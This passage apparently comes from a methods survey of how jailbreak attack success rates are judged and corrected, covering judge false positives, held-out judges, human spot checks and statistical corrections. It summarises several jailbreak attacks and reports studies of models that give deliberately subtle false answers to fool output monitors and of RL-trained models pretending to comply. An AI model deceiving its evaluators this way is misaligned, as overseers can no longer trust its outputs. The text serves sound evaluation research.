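The researchers also used GPT-5.2 as an independent verifier. Evaluator accuracy, measured against its labels, rose from 72% to 89% after they replaced the evaluators in the unstable categories. People checked a sample of the verifier's labels, but both percentages still measure agreement with another model. The study provides more evidence about the weakness of phrase matching than about two good model judges.

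An attack called adaptive random search appears to show a similar effect. According to *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the attack's developers reported a 100% success rate with a GPT-4 judge, but it scored 78% to 93% on JailbreakBench, which uses Llama 3 70B as its judge. At one point the paper attributes the difference to the stricter judge, but the 100% comes from a different benchmark, AdvBench, so the behaviours changed too. Working out how much of the gap comes from the judge would require scores from both judges on the same replies.

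### REPRO and its 100% success rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed's own attack, REPRO, reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on all 36 targets. It starts with 24 prompts per behaviour. A small language model rewrites and combines the most successful ones, and a judge based on Qwen3-8B labels the target's replies. The same judge guides the search, stops it when it labels a reply a success, and produces the reported ASR.

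Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that this setup counts the judge's false positives as successes, so they describe the figures as relative to this judge. They explain that 100% means the search eventually succeeded on every behaviour, with no fixed number of tries.

The query records cover 211 behaviours. The median search used 24 replies, the average 161 and the longest 5,589, so the judge had far more chances to make a mistake on some behaviours than on others.

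A false success can also affect later searches. REPRO stores prompts that the judge accepted and can include up to eight of them in the first 24 prompts for another behaviour. It also carries its list of useful strategies from one target to the next, so the 36 results aren't independent.

Their component tests provide some evidence against a steady stream of false positives. In one test, they chose the attack's strategies at random and allowed up to 100 rounds per behaviour, and the search failed on six of 50 behaviours against GPT-4o-mini. If those six runs used all 100 rounds, the judge scored more than 12,000 replies without wrongly accepting one. Its errors must then be very rare on some behaviours, but they could still be common on others, or on the replies that a better-guided search finds.

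### Which judge was stricter?

To check their judge, Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored the attacks it had counted as successes on JailbreakBench and HarmBench. They used those benchmarks' grading instructions, but not the judge models that the benchmarks specify. All of the roughly 2,600 attacks still counted as successes.

The second check kept the original instructions and changed the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed sampled 365 saved replies, of which 165 came from five targets on AdvBench and 200 from GPT-4o-mini on JailbreakBench. They compared the labels of Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 and Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. These are the counts as the paper's caption defines them:

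| Pair of judges | Both accept | Both reject | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GPT-4 | 183 | 122 | 54 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B and Mistral | 214 | 119 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-4 and Mistral | 178 | 131 | 11 | 45 |

The paper's text describes the first row with the captioned columns swapped. It states that GPT-4 accepted a reply that Qwen3-8B had rejected in 54 of the 60 disagreements, and concludes that Qwen3-8B is the stricter judge. GPT-4 rejected 6 of the 189 replies that Qwen3-8B accepted (3%) if the text is correct, but 54 of 237 (23%) if the caption is correct.

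The totals support the caption. Each judge's accepted replies add up to the same number in both of its rows: 237 for Qwen3-8B, 189 for GPT-4 and 223 for Mistral. If the last two columns were the wrong way round, Qwen3-8B would have accepted 189 replies in the first row and 223 in the second, even though every row covers the same 365 replies. Swapping the columns in only some of the rows doesn't make the totals match either. Unless the counts are wrong, Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three judges.

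Alotaibi and Ahmed also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

For the judges Qwen3-8B and GPT-4, the observed agreement p is 0.84 and the chance agreement c is 0.51. This gives a kappa of 0.67, which usually counts as substantial agreement. But kappa stays the same if the two judges swap places, so it can't show which one is more lenient.

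The text's conclusion that a different judge would raise REPRO's success rates would also fail because those rates are already 100%. Re-scoring can only lower them or leave them unchanged.

These results do not establish that 23% of REPRO's successes are false, because GPT-4 may have wrongly rejected some harmful replies, and the sample deliberately included about 30% negatives and covered only five of the 36 targets. The pairwise counts also imply that Mistral agreed with Qwen3-8B on at least 36 of the 54 replies that GPT-4 rejected. A majority vote of the three judges would have overturned between 12 and 18 of Qwen3-8B's 237 positives, or 5% to 8%. Human labellers would need to determine whether the majority or GPT-4 was right.

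Re-scoring with new instructions overturned none of about 2,600 successes, while GPT-4 with the original instructions rejected nearly a quarter of the sampled replies that Qwen3-8B had accepted. The two checks used different samples, but the difference in results suggests that the new instructions did little to make the re-scoring independent of the original judgment.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend re-scoring a sample of solved behaviours with a judge that was not used in the search, and having people label the same sample. They would report the share of false successes next to the attack success rate (ASR), and they consider this the most valuable addition to their study. The check is even more important if their own judge was the lenient one.

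### Judges that agree and are wrong

A held-out judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues used their human-labelled replies to test how often different judges fail together. They defined a concordance score for each reply. If p is the share of judges that label the reply harmful, then

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

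with p log₂ p counted as 0 when p is 0. The score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores only 0.19.

They averaged this score over the replies to each behaviour and compared it with the judges' accuracy. On several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' graded scores didn't help much either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages showed no clear relationship with the human ratings.

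They then measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, a judge would be as accurate on those replies as on any others. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Even when one of the other judges was right, a judge's accuracy was between 34% and 45%.

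The number of difficult replies supports the same conclusion. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, at most one would be right on 24% of replies, or about 660 in a set the size of the balanced one used to compare the judges (2,746 replies). Schwinn and colleagues collected 971 such replies into a benchmark called JudgeStressTest.

All of these replies had passed StrongREJECT's filter, so the results are more relevant to re-scoring, where the second judge mainly scores replies the first has accepted. They don't show how often judges are wrong about the same ordinary replies.

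Schwinn and colleagues also tried keeping only the 41 behaviours on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. But they chose the behaviours using the same accuracy results they then reported, so the figure would probably be lower on new replies. A benchmark limited to these behaviours would also omit the requests on which judges are least accurate.

### What a second judge can remove

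Koo and colleagues changed only the judge's prompt when they re-scored AMIS. This can correct mistakes that come from the prompt's wording, but rewording is unlikely to help if the judge model can't distinguish working instructions from invented ones.

Changing only the judge model can correct for the original model's quirks but leaves any faults in the scoring procedure. The three judges in REPRO's comparison used the same rubric and saw only the first 2,000 characters of each reply, so none of them could detect a long reply that turned harmless after that point.

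Training a second judge on separate data helps only if the labels are also independent of the first judge. The small StrongREJECT classifier, for example, is a poor check on the rubric judge that labelled its training data. A classifier trained on human labels would be a better check, especially if its training examples included long, fluent but useless replies from attacks.

Even unrelated judges can fail on the same unusual text. During judge selection for IHO, Aegis-Guard counted empty replies as successes, while Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high scores to the incoherent text that Circuit Breakers produces. A panel with both versions of Llama Guard would count that mistake twice.

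Panels reduce errors when the judges are independent. If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies, a majority of them will wrongly flag only 0.7%. Requiring all three to agree lowers this to about 0.01%, but if each judge catches 80% of harmful replies, the panel catches only 51%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel's false positive rate stays at 5% under either rule.

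A panel that guides or stops the search has the same problem as a single judge used the same way. With a false-positive rate of 0.7% per reply, the majority panel would have about a 52% chance of recording a false success within 100 tries. The panel is more useful outside the search, where it is applied once, to the reply the search has chosen.

### Using up a held-out judge

A held-out judge can influence which attack gets published even if no individual search uses it. Researchers often try many versions of an attack, score each with the held-out judge and keep the best. This selection is itself a search that uses the held-out judge.

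For example, suppose 20 versions of an attack are equally good, and the held-out judge wrongly confirms an average of five successes per 100 behaviours for each. If the errors are independent, the version with the most false confirmations will have about nine by chance. Researchers who publish the version with the highest ASR will tend to pick one with more false confirmations than average.

Repeated tuning can also exploit a consistent bias in the held-out judge. If that judge overrates long replies, changes that lengthen replies will raise the score, and the researchers will keep them. This can happen even if the researchers don't know why the score rises and the search never calls that judge.

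Across the field, public judges become less useful as independent checks as more attacks are optimised against them. HarmBench's classifier has been available since 2024, and researchers use it both to guide attacks and to score them. StrongREJECT is a held-out judge for JSB but an in-loop judge for IHO. IHO's developers plan to release their trained attackers, and anyone who builds on one and reports StrongREJECT scores will be using a judge that the attacker was already optimised against.

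It is safer to use one held-out judge during development and save another for a single final scoring. If researchers change the attack after seeing the final result, they need a new judge for the next final scoring. A fresh sample of human labels can replace the final judge, but it also becomes part of the tuning if researchers reuse it to choose between versions of the attack.

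## Overrated outputs that attack authors found in their own results

Several attack developers have described harmless replies that their own judges counted as successes. These examples show what a judge's mistakes look like, which error rates don't. The replies range from blank forms to confident instructions that don't work, and a search can score well by eliciting any of them.

### A form with the blanks left in

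Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who developed adaptive random search, describe the clearest case of overrated outputs in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their prompts ask for numbered steps in a fixed layout. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

Some replies from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 repeated this layout, with an opening line of agreement and five steps, but each step had a placeholder instead of content. GPT-4 gave these replies 10 out of 10, although its instructions reserve that score for comprehensive answers. A simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases also accepted them.

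A blank form has most of the outward signs of compliance: the name of the harmful task, a promise to help, a set of steps and no refusal. Even the promise came from the attack, which used a feature of Anthropic's interface that lets the user write the start of the reply.

The Claude models don't provide the probabilities that random search needs, so the attack sampled replies repeatedly instead. With a single try at each of 50 requests, the success rate was 14% by GPT-4's judgment and 68% by the phrase search. GPT-4's figure rose to 64% with ten tries and 100% with a hundred, but the rise alone doesn't show how many of these successes were real.

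Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected all the replies by hand and found significant numbers of false positives only on Claude 2.1. They marked its 100% success rate with a warning but did not publish a corrected rate. They also re-scored their attacks on ten models with other judges, partly to guard against overfitting to GPT-4. Like GPT-4, Llama 3 70B gave every attack a 100% success rate, while Llama Guard 2 gave them 86% to 98%. Claude 2.1 was not among the ten, so the comparison doesn't show whether either judge would have caught the blank forms.

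### Broken text

Some overrated replies consist only of special tokens, such as the markers for an unknown word or the end of a text. Chouldechova and colleagues recount that Huang and colleagues, who developed Generation Exploitation, filtered out such replies after noticing that their judge had flagged them.

A classifier scores every input, and one trained on ordinary replies may not have learned to give wordless replies low scores. The attack's sampling settings make the target's output more random, so wordless replies are more likely than in normal use. The attack then keeps only the highest-scoring of 392 replies, so it can select one overrated wordless reply over 391 ordinary refusals.

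Geisler and colleagues report a less clear case from their REINFORCE attack on Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers. The defended model's replies often broke down into stutter-like text towards the end, but the researchers saw no systematic problems with the judge. The two observations are compatible, because a reply may give harmful information before it breaks down.

Geisler and colleagues' figures offer some support for this. The judge counted 46% of the attacks as successful from the first 128 tokens of the reply and 50% from the first 512. If the stuttering mostly comes late, it can't explain most of these successes. But the judge may also have overrated the fluent openings, and the examples they cite as evidence that the judge is sound show only the first six lines of each reply.

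The 50% figure covers only behaviours on which the attack had already broken the undefended model, and the attack started from the harmful replies in those runs. From its usual starting point, it succeeded on 23% of all the behaviours.

### Mistakes that come from the disguise

Best-of-N jailbreaking disguises a request by scrambling its text or putting it into an image or a recording, and this causes some false positives. Hughes and colleagues found that target models sometimes unscrambled the text as if it were a puzzle, described the image, or transcribed the recording, without carrying out the request. These replies repeated the harmful request in plain words, and the judge wrongly classified them as compliance.

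Other false positives were clarifying questions, replies that stopped after an introduction, or stories with no usable information. Hughes and colleagues counted even incomplete information as a success if it was relevant to the request, but these replies did not meet that low standard.

They added three filters to stop such replies from ending the search. A reply had to be longer than 50 words and differ from the request by more than eight words, and it could not contain certain phrases typical of puzzle-solving. The length rule also removed most replies in the wrong language, because these tended to be short.

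They list a "false positive rate" for each target without defining it. It is probably the share of the judge's flags that the human reviewers overturned. It can hardly be the share of harmless replies that the judge flagged, because even a 1% rate would make most searches of up to 10,000 tries end on a false positive.

| Target | Input | "False positive rate" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 1% |
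| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Text | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Images | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Text | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | Text | 43% |

If this reading is right, the attack success rate (ASR) from the judge alone would have been about 100% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for the version with Circuit Breakers. After human review, the rates were 94% and 52%. Relying on the judge alone would have hidden most of the defence's effect. StrongREJECT similarly overstated another attack's success against the same defence.

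### Willing but empty

Souly and colleagues use the term "empty jailbreaks" for attacks that overcome a refusal without getting a useful answer. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper showed the beginning of a reply that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. The full replies that Souly and colleagues got were generally empty or incoherent.

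The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. An ordinary attack can't test this, because a poor reply may reflect either unwillingness or inability. They therefore applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, so that any worse answers would reflect reduced ability. They also applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

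A search whose judge mainly checks for refusals will select a disguise that removes the refusal even if the disguise also ruins the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated replies by an average of 0.48 compared with human labellers, and the rubric from the original PAIR attack overrated them by 0.15. The HarmBench classifier's average error was only 0.01, though overrated and underrated replies can cancel out in an average.

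PAIR remained among the most effective attacks under Souly and colleagues' stricter rubric, so an attack can use a judge's feedback and still get detailed harmful answers.

### Confident and wrong

A reply can also be specific and fluent but false. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of "hallucinated" jailbreak. The target may invent facts, give instructions that can't work, drift off the subject, contradict itself, or argue against the hateful message it was supposed to write.

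Mei and colleagues' evaluation method, BabyBLUE, starts with the HarmBench classifier and puts the replies it flags through further checks. Depending on the request, these include running generated code in an isolated environment and comparing technical claims with answers from experts. In a set of 200 replies that humans also reviewed, the classifier flagged 110, of which 40 were false positives. The extra checks removed 29 of the 40 and wrongly removed two of the 70 real successes, which raised precision from 64% to 86%. Half of the replies came from a dataset the team built around hard-to-judge cases, so the classifier's precision may be higher on ordinary replies.

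Attacks lost far more of their apparent successes to these checks than plain requests did. The table gives the ASR on the new dataset before and after the extra checks. GCG-M and PEZ both add optimised, often unreadable text to the request.

| Method | Vicuna 7B: HarmBench | Vicuna 7B: BabyBLUE | Mistral 7B: HarmBench | Mistral 7B: BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
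| PAIR | 50% | 28% | 47% | 31% |
| GCG-M | 58% | 27% | 57% | 31% |
| PEZ | 65% | 23% | 50% | 20% |

This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks make answers worse. It could also reflect the difficulty of the requests, if the few that succeed without an attack are mostly ones the target can answer well.

False instructions count as false positives if success means real potential for harm, but not under the guideline in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If accuracy matters and the judge can't check it, nothing steers the search toward true answers over invented ones. BabyBLUE has a similar weakness when it lacks an expert answer, because it then relies on a language model's own knowledge.

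More capable targets should make fewer accidental errors, but they may give deliberately false answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. The tendency to respond this way varies unpredictably even within a model family, and more capable models are better at it.

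These replies fooled every output monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tested. A held-out judge that reads the same text may therefore repeat the in-loop judge's mistake, and so may a human labeller without expert knowledge. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reliably detected the deception, but a researcher attacking a commercial model through its public interface can't see those activations.

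### When training rewards pretence

Reinforcement learning can make occasional empty answers common, because it makes rewarded outputs more likely. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a case in which researchers used reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals. The training changed the target model, whereas a jailbreak search changes only the prompt, but the case illustrates the same incentive.

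The trained models pretended to fulfil requests even when they couldn't. On a test with questions about things that don't exist, they almost always answered as if those things did. The researchers then trained them for fifty more steps, rewarding them for correctly acknowledging when they couldn't complete a request. This substantially reduced the fabrication, more in Llama than in Qwen. The models largely kept their general abilities and still complied with harmful requests, including on BabyBLUE, which checks whether the harmful content is real.

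An attacker model trained on a judge's scores could learn to write prompts that bring out this kind of pretence. A stricter cutoff for final scoring, like the one in Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, reduces the number of false successes in the results but doesn't change which replies the training rewards.

### The limits of pattern filters

Geisler and colleagues suggest adding filters like those in Best-of-N to other judges. Such filters take little compute and are easy to explain, but designers can write them only for mistakes they have noticed. The Best-of-N filters are also specific to the attack. A rule against puzzle-solving phrases would not catch Claude 2.1's blank forms, and the 50-word minimum would not stop a long reply full of invented facts.

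Some false positives got past the filters even in Best-of-N, so reviewers still had to reclassify results. A search with feedback could make this worse. If the filter rejects short replies, the attacker may ask for longer ones, which pass whether or not they are more useful. More and more of the remaining errors will be of kinds that nobody has described.

Filters can also discard real successes. Cygnet, a commercial model with several defences, often ended its replies with a message that the system had cut it off. In one version of the attack, about 90% of the replies that the judge flagged contained this message. If the listed false positive rate of 20% is the share that reviewers overturned, a filter for the message would discard at least 70 harmful replies out of every 100 flagged. In those replies, the model had given useful information before the defence stopped it.

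*GuidedBench* (2025) defines its false-positive patterns by meaning. One covers replies that agree to help and then refuse without giving any useful information, but excludes those that give harmful information and then add a disclaimer. Another covers general advice that mentions neither the key items nor the key steps. A phrase search can't make these distinctions, so the researchers used a language model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, to sort the false positives. This makes the filter more flexible but adds another judge that can make mistakes.

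Newer judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the best of six judges, JADES, wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless replies in a set that contained no refusals. A long search can still produce many false successes at that rate.

### How far to trust a self-report

One blank form with a score of 10 proves that a judge can make that mistake but doesn't show how often, because researchers choose which examples to print and seldom say how many replies they checked or how many they rejected. Andriushchenko and colleagues say such errors were rare on other models but give no counts.

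Developers also have a reason to check successes less carefully than failures, since every success they overturn weakens their attack's results. This makes the false positives they do report more credible, but a paper that reports none is weak evidence that there were none. Researchers who introduce a new judge, as Souly and colleagues and Mei and colleagues did, have the opposite incentive, to emphasise the failings of existing judges, so their comparisons need independent checks too.

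FAR.AI used a more careful procedure for its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues had reviewers label again all 84 replies on which the judge had disagreed with the first human label, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers confirmed eight of the ten apparent false positives and 58 of the 74 apparent misses. They agreed with the judge on the other 18 replies, about a fifth of the total.

Blind review kept the reviewers from favouring either the judge or the first labeller. However, they looked only at cases where the two disagreed, so the second round could lower the judge's measured error rate but not raise it. If both had mistaken an empty reply for a harmful one, the reviewers did not see it.

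## Human spot checks and corrected success rates

Attack developers' own examples show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. To find out how often it makes them, people have to label a random sample of the replies behind a reported attack success rate (ASR). Fifty labels are enough to show whether an ASR of 90% is roughly right or badly inflated. They can also give a corrected figure if they come from the right replies.

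### Drawing the sample

A spot check of one attack on one target model can follow these steps:

1. Freeze the attack, including its prompts, budget, cutoffs and judges, and run it on every behaviour.
2. Save all the replies, and mark the one that made each behaviour count as a success.
3. Draw about 50 of the marked replies at random, or take all of them if there are fewer than 100.
4. Write down what counts as harmful compliance, and try out the wording on about ten other replies.
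5. Have two people label each reply separately, seeing only the original request and the reply.
6. Have a third person settle any disagreements without seeing the judge's verdict.

The labels apply only to the version of the attack that produced the labeled replies. If researchers change a cutoff after reading the labels, they need a new run and a new sample.

The human spot check samples one reply per behaviour because the attack success rate (ASR) counts behaviours. A sample drawn from all the replies the judge marked as successful jailbreaks would consist largely of replies for the behaviours it flagged most often.

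Each attack and target needs its own sample because judges err more on some than on others. Timm and colleagues found that their judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and none from Claude Opus 4.7. Small samples give imprecise error rates, however. The judge wrongly flagged none of 20 harmless replies about biological weapons, but its true error rate on such replies could still be as high as 16%.

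The written criterion has to cover awkward cases. Timm and colleagues told labellers to count a reply as a success if it opens with a refusal but then gives specific, usable help, and not if it promises help but never delivers it. They also excluded harmful answers to a question other than the one asked. The criterion needs a rule for partial answers too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts "partially successful" replies as successes, but a stricter study could reasonably count them as failures.

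Annotators may be more likely to call a reply harmful if they know that a judge flagged it or that it came from their own group's new attack. Mixing in replies from rival attacks and replies that the judge did not flag makes the source and the verdict harder to guess. This blinding is never complete, because some attacks leave an obvious layout or style in the reply.

### Why chosen examples and older labels don't serve

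A few printed examples may not show even a very common error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Against Vicuna 7B, a trained classifier counted 40 of 50 behaviours as successes. The researchers read the 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. At least 21 of the 40 successes were therefore false, which puts precision at 48% at most, but examples chosen from the other 19 might not have shown the problem.

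An informal human check is better than none but hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Their model judge found at least one success on 50% of the requests, while they estimated about 42% from their own reading. They call this estimate informal because they had no written criterion. They also warn that similar totals don't prove that people and a judge agree on individual replies. A judge could mark 25 requests as successes, be right about 15 and miss six others, and its total would still be close to the human count of 21.

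Labels from an older dataset have a different problem because they cover none of the new attack's replies. Gao sensibly recommends measuring a judge on replies from the study in question, but illustrates the correction with the 83.5% precision from HarmBench's validation set. Multiplying a reported ASR of 90% by that precision gives 75%, whatever the new attack's replies contain.

### A worked example

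If people label 50 final judge-positives and find 35 harmful, the estimated precision is 70%. A 95% Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed precision, n is the number of replies and z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 50, it runs from 56% to 81%. Multiplying a reported ASR of 90% by the precision gives 63%, with a range of about 51% to 73%.

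| Replies labelled | Found harmful | 95% interval for precision | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% | 51–73% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% | 54–70% |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% | 57–68% |

These intervals assume that the sample is a small part of all the successes. On a benchmark of 100 behaviours, a 90% ASR means only 90 final positives. Labelling the 40 outside the sample would remove the sampling error for this run, but would not show how the attack performs on other behaviours.

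Fifty human labels are enough to detect a badly inflated attack success rate, but too few to rank two attacks with similar rates. If 35 of 50 of the judge's positives are actually harmful for one attack and 30 of 50 for another, the 95% interval for the difference in precision runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points.

The corrected 63% counts only behaviours for which the judge accepted a harmful reply. The judge may also have rejected harmful replies for some of the 10% of behaviours recorded as failures. For the other 27%, the search stopped at a false positive, and further tries might have succeeded. The attack may therefore be able to elicit harmful replies for more than 63% of behaviours.

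### Sampling the replies that the judge rejected

Researchers should also sample the replies the judge rejected if missed successes could change their conclusion, for example when they compare defences or use a judge with low recall. This takes more labels. If 1% of the rejected replies are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one only 39% of the time. Reading the highest-scoring rejected replies finds misses faster, but those replies aren't a random sample, so researchers can't use them directly to estimate how many misses there are.

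Some apparent negatives may be cases where the judge didn't answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a judge model without the usual safety restrictions to reduce refusals to process harmful text. If a script records refusals as "not harmful", it may miss the worst replies, so it is safer to count refusals separately.

A sample with equal numbers of flagged and rejected replies gives the right precision for the judge, but the wrong false positive rate and recall unless researchers weight the results. If a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and 70 of the flagged replies and 18 of the rejected ones are harmful, its false positive rate is 30 / 912, or 3.3%, and its recall is 70 / 88, or 80%. In a sample of 50 flagged and 50 rejected replies, about 35 of the flagged replies and 1 of the rejected ones would be harmful. The unweighted false positive rate would then be 15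 / 64, or 23%, and the unweighted recall 35 / 36, or 97%.

Timm and colleagues balanced 400 of their 600 replies this way and calculated error rates from the raw counts. If their judge flagged fewer than half of the replies in the full runs, its false positive rate is probably below the reported 2.3%, and it probably misses more than the reported 23.6% of harmful replies.

In a balanced sample, the overall disagreement rate can be lower than the share of successes that are false. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, reports 94% agreement with people for one judge and 98% for another. Every disagreement was a false success, and the successes each judge labeled made up half of its sample, so 12% and 4% of those successes were false, twice the overall disagreement rates.

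### Three corrections

The simplest correction is the one in the worked example:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both use this correction. With a random sample of final positives, it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the attack returned a harmful reply that the judge accepted. The search can't bias this estimate because the sampled replies went through the same search as the replies they represent. As Gao points out, the correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge rejected. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, calculated precision from all the labelled judge-positives, which can overcorrect an attack success rate that counts a behaviour as a success after just one harmful reply.

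The Rogan-Gladen estimator, devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, handles both kinds of error. It solves the one-try ASR formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported ASR − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate reports a 26% success rate, the corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimator because the labelled set can contain a different share of positive cases from the results it corrects. The judge's recall and false positive rate must be the same in both.

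Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's rate for all the results and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a random sample:

corrected ASR = reported ASR + average of (human label − judge label),

where each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the judge reports 90% overall, flags 88 of 100 sampled results and people find 62 of the 100 harmful, the estimate is 90 − 26 = 64%. The human labels alone would give 62%. The method adds two points because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer judge-positives than the full results.

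A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected ASR = human rate in sample + λ × (judge rate overall − judge rate in sample).

With λ = 1, PPI++ is the same as plain prediction-powered inference. If the judge is poor, λ moves towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that PPI++ is more stable than Rogan-Gladen with weak judges. However, PPI++ needs human labels on outputs from the particular model under test.

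| Correction | Labels it needs | What it assumes | What goes wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by precision | Random final positives from this attack and target | Few missed successes | Researchers reuse a precision measured on other replies |
| Rogan-Gladen | Harmful and harmless replies | The judge errs equally often on the labelled replies and the results | The search makes many tries or finds replies that fool the judge |
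| Prediction-powered inference | Random results from this attack and target, including failures | The sample represents all the results | One rejected reply stands in for a whole failed search |

The choice of correction method can matter as much as the choice of judge. *ATTCK-R* reports an average ASR of 70.6%. Multiplying this by the precision in its human-labelled sample gives 62%, the Rogan-Gladen correction with unrounded error rates gives 81%, and prediction-powered inference gives 72%.

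None of the three figures is a sound correction here. People found violations in 44% of the labelled conversations, far below the reported attack success rate (ASR), so the sample doesn't represent the final results. The 44% also includes any violation, whereas the ASR includes only severe ones. Labelling a random sample of the final results, with the same definition of success, would bring the three figures closer together, and most of the remaining gap would come from missed successes.

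### Error rates from the wrong replies

The Rogan-Gladen correction fails for long searches, even if the error rates used are correct for single replies. It is the most tempting correction for jailbreak papers because it seems to let researchers reuse published error rates. In the earlier example with 100 tries per behaviour, the judge missed no real successes and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, and the reported success rate was 74.4% when the real rate was about 29%. The estimator gives (0.744 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 74.1%. It removes almost none of the error because the formula is meant for one verdict per behaviour, and the search collected up to 100.

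The formula would work with the false positive rate for a whole search. On the behaviours that the attack could not break, 100 tries produced a false success 63.4% of the time. Putting that figure into the formula gives 30%, the share of behaviours that the attack could break. But to measure this rate, people would have to read every reply from many complete searches. Nguyen and colleagues say that validation should cover the whole procedure of selecting and combining replies, since a judge tested on single replies may do worse when its scores are used to pick the best of many.

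Steering the search towards the judge's errors can defeat the correction even with one verdict per behaviour. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless replies but 30% of harmless replies produced by an optimised attack, and catches 90% of harmful ones. If the attack truly succeeds 10% of the time, the reported ASR is 36%. Correcting it with the 5% rate gives (0.36 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is still about 36%.

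The statistical theory doesn't cover a search guided by a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the labelled sample and the results are independent when it derives the estimator's accuracy in large samples. Fiedler explicitly excludes adaptive data collection from his analysis, and a judge-guided search is adaptive.

A mismatch distorts the corrected rate more when the judge is weak. The denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. When the true success rate is low, a small error in the assumed false positive rate shifts the corrected rate by roughly 1/J times as much. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* correctly classified about 57% of an even mix of harmful and harmless replies, which implies a J of 0.14. An error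 of one percentage point would then shift the corrected rate by about seven points.

Fiedler shows that this can reverse a comparison. In a test where a judge had to decide whether answers to biology questions were correct, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points. A judge's J could also differ in this way between two attacks or two defences.

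A small error in the judge's estimated false positive rate can change a corrected success rate substantially. The evaluator behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flags 37.9% of safe replies and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. If it flagged 40% of a system's replies, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a true rate of about 5%. If its false positive rate on that system were actually 35%, the corrected rate would be about 10%, and at 41% it would be negative. MLCommons warns against reading the raw rates as precise estimates and grades systems against a fixed reference scored by the same evaluator. This comparison cancels errors common to all systems, but not a tendency to misread one system more often than another.

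### Collecting several positives per behaviour

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several judge-positives for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each has a probability π of being harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that N positives include at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − π)^N.

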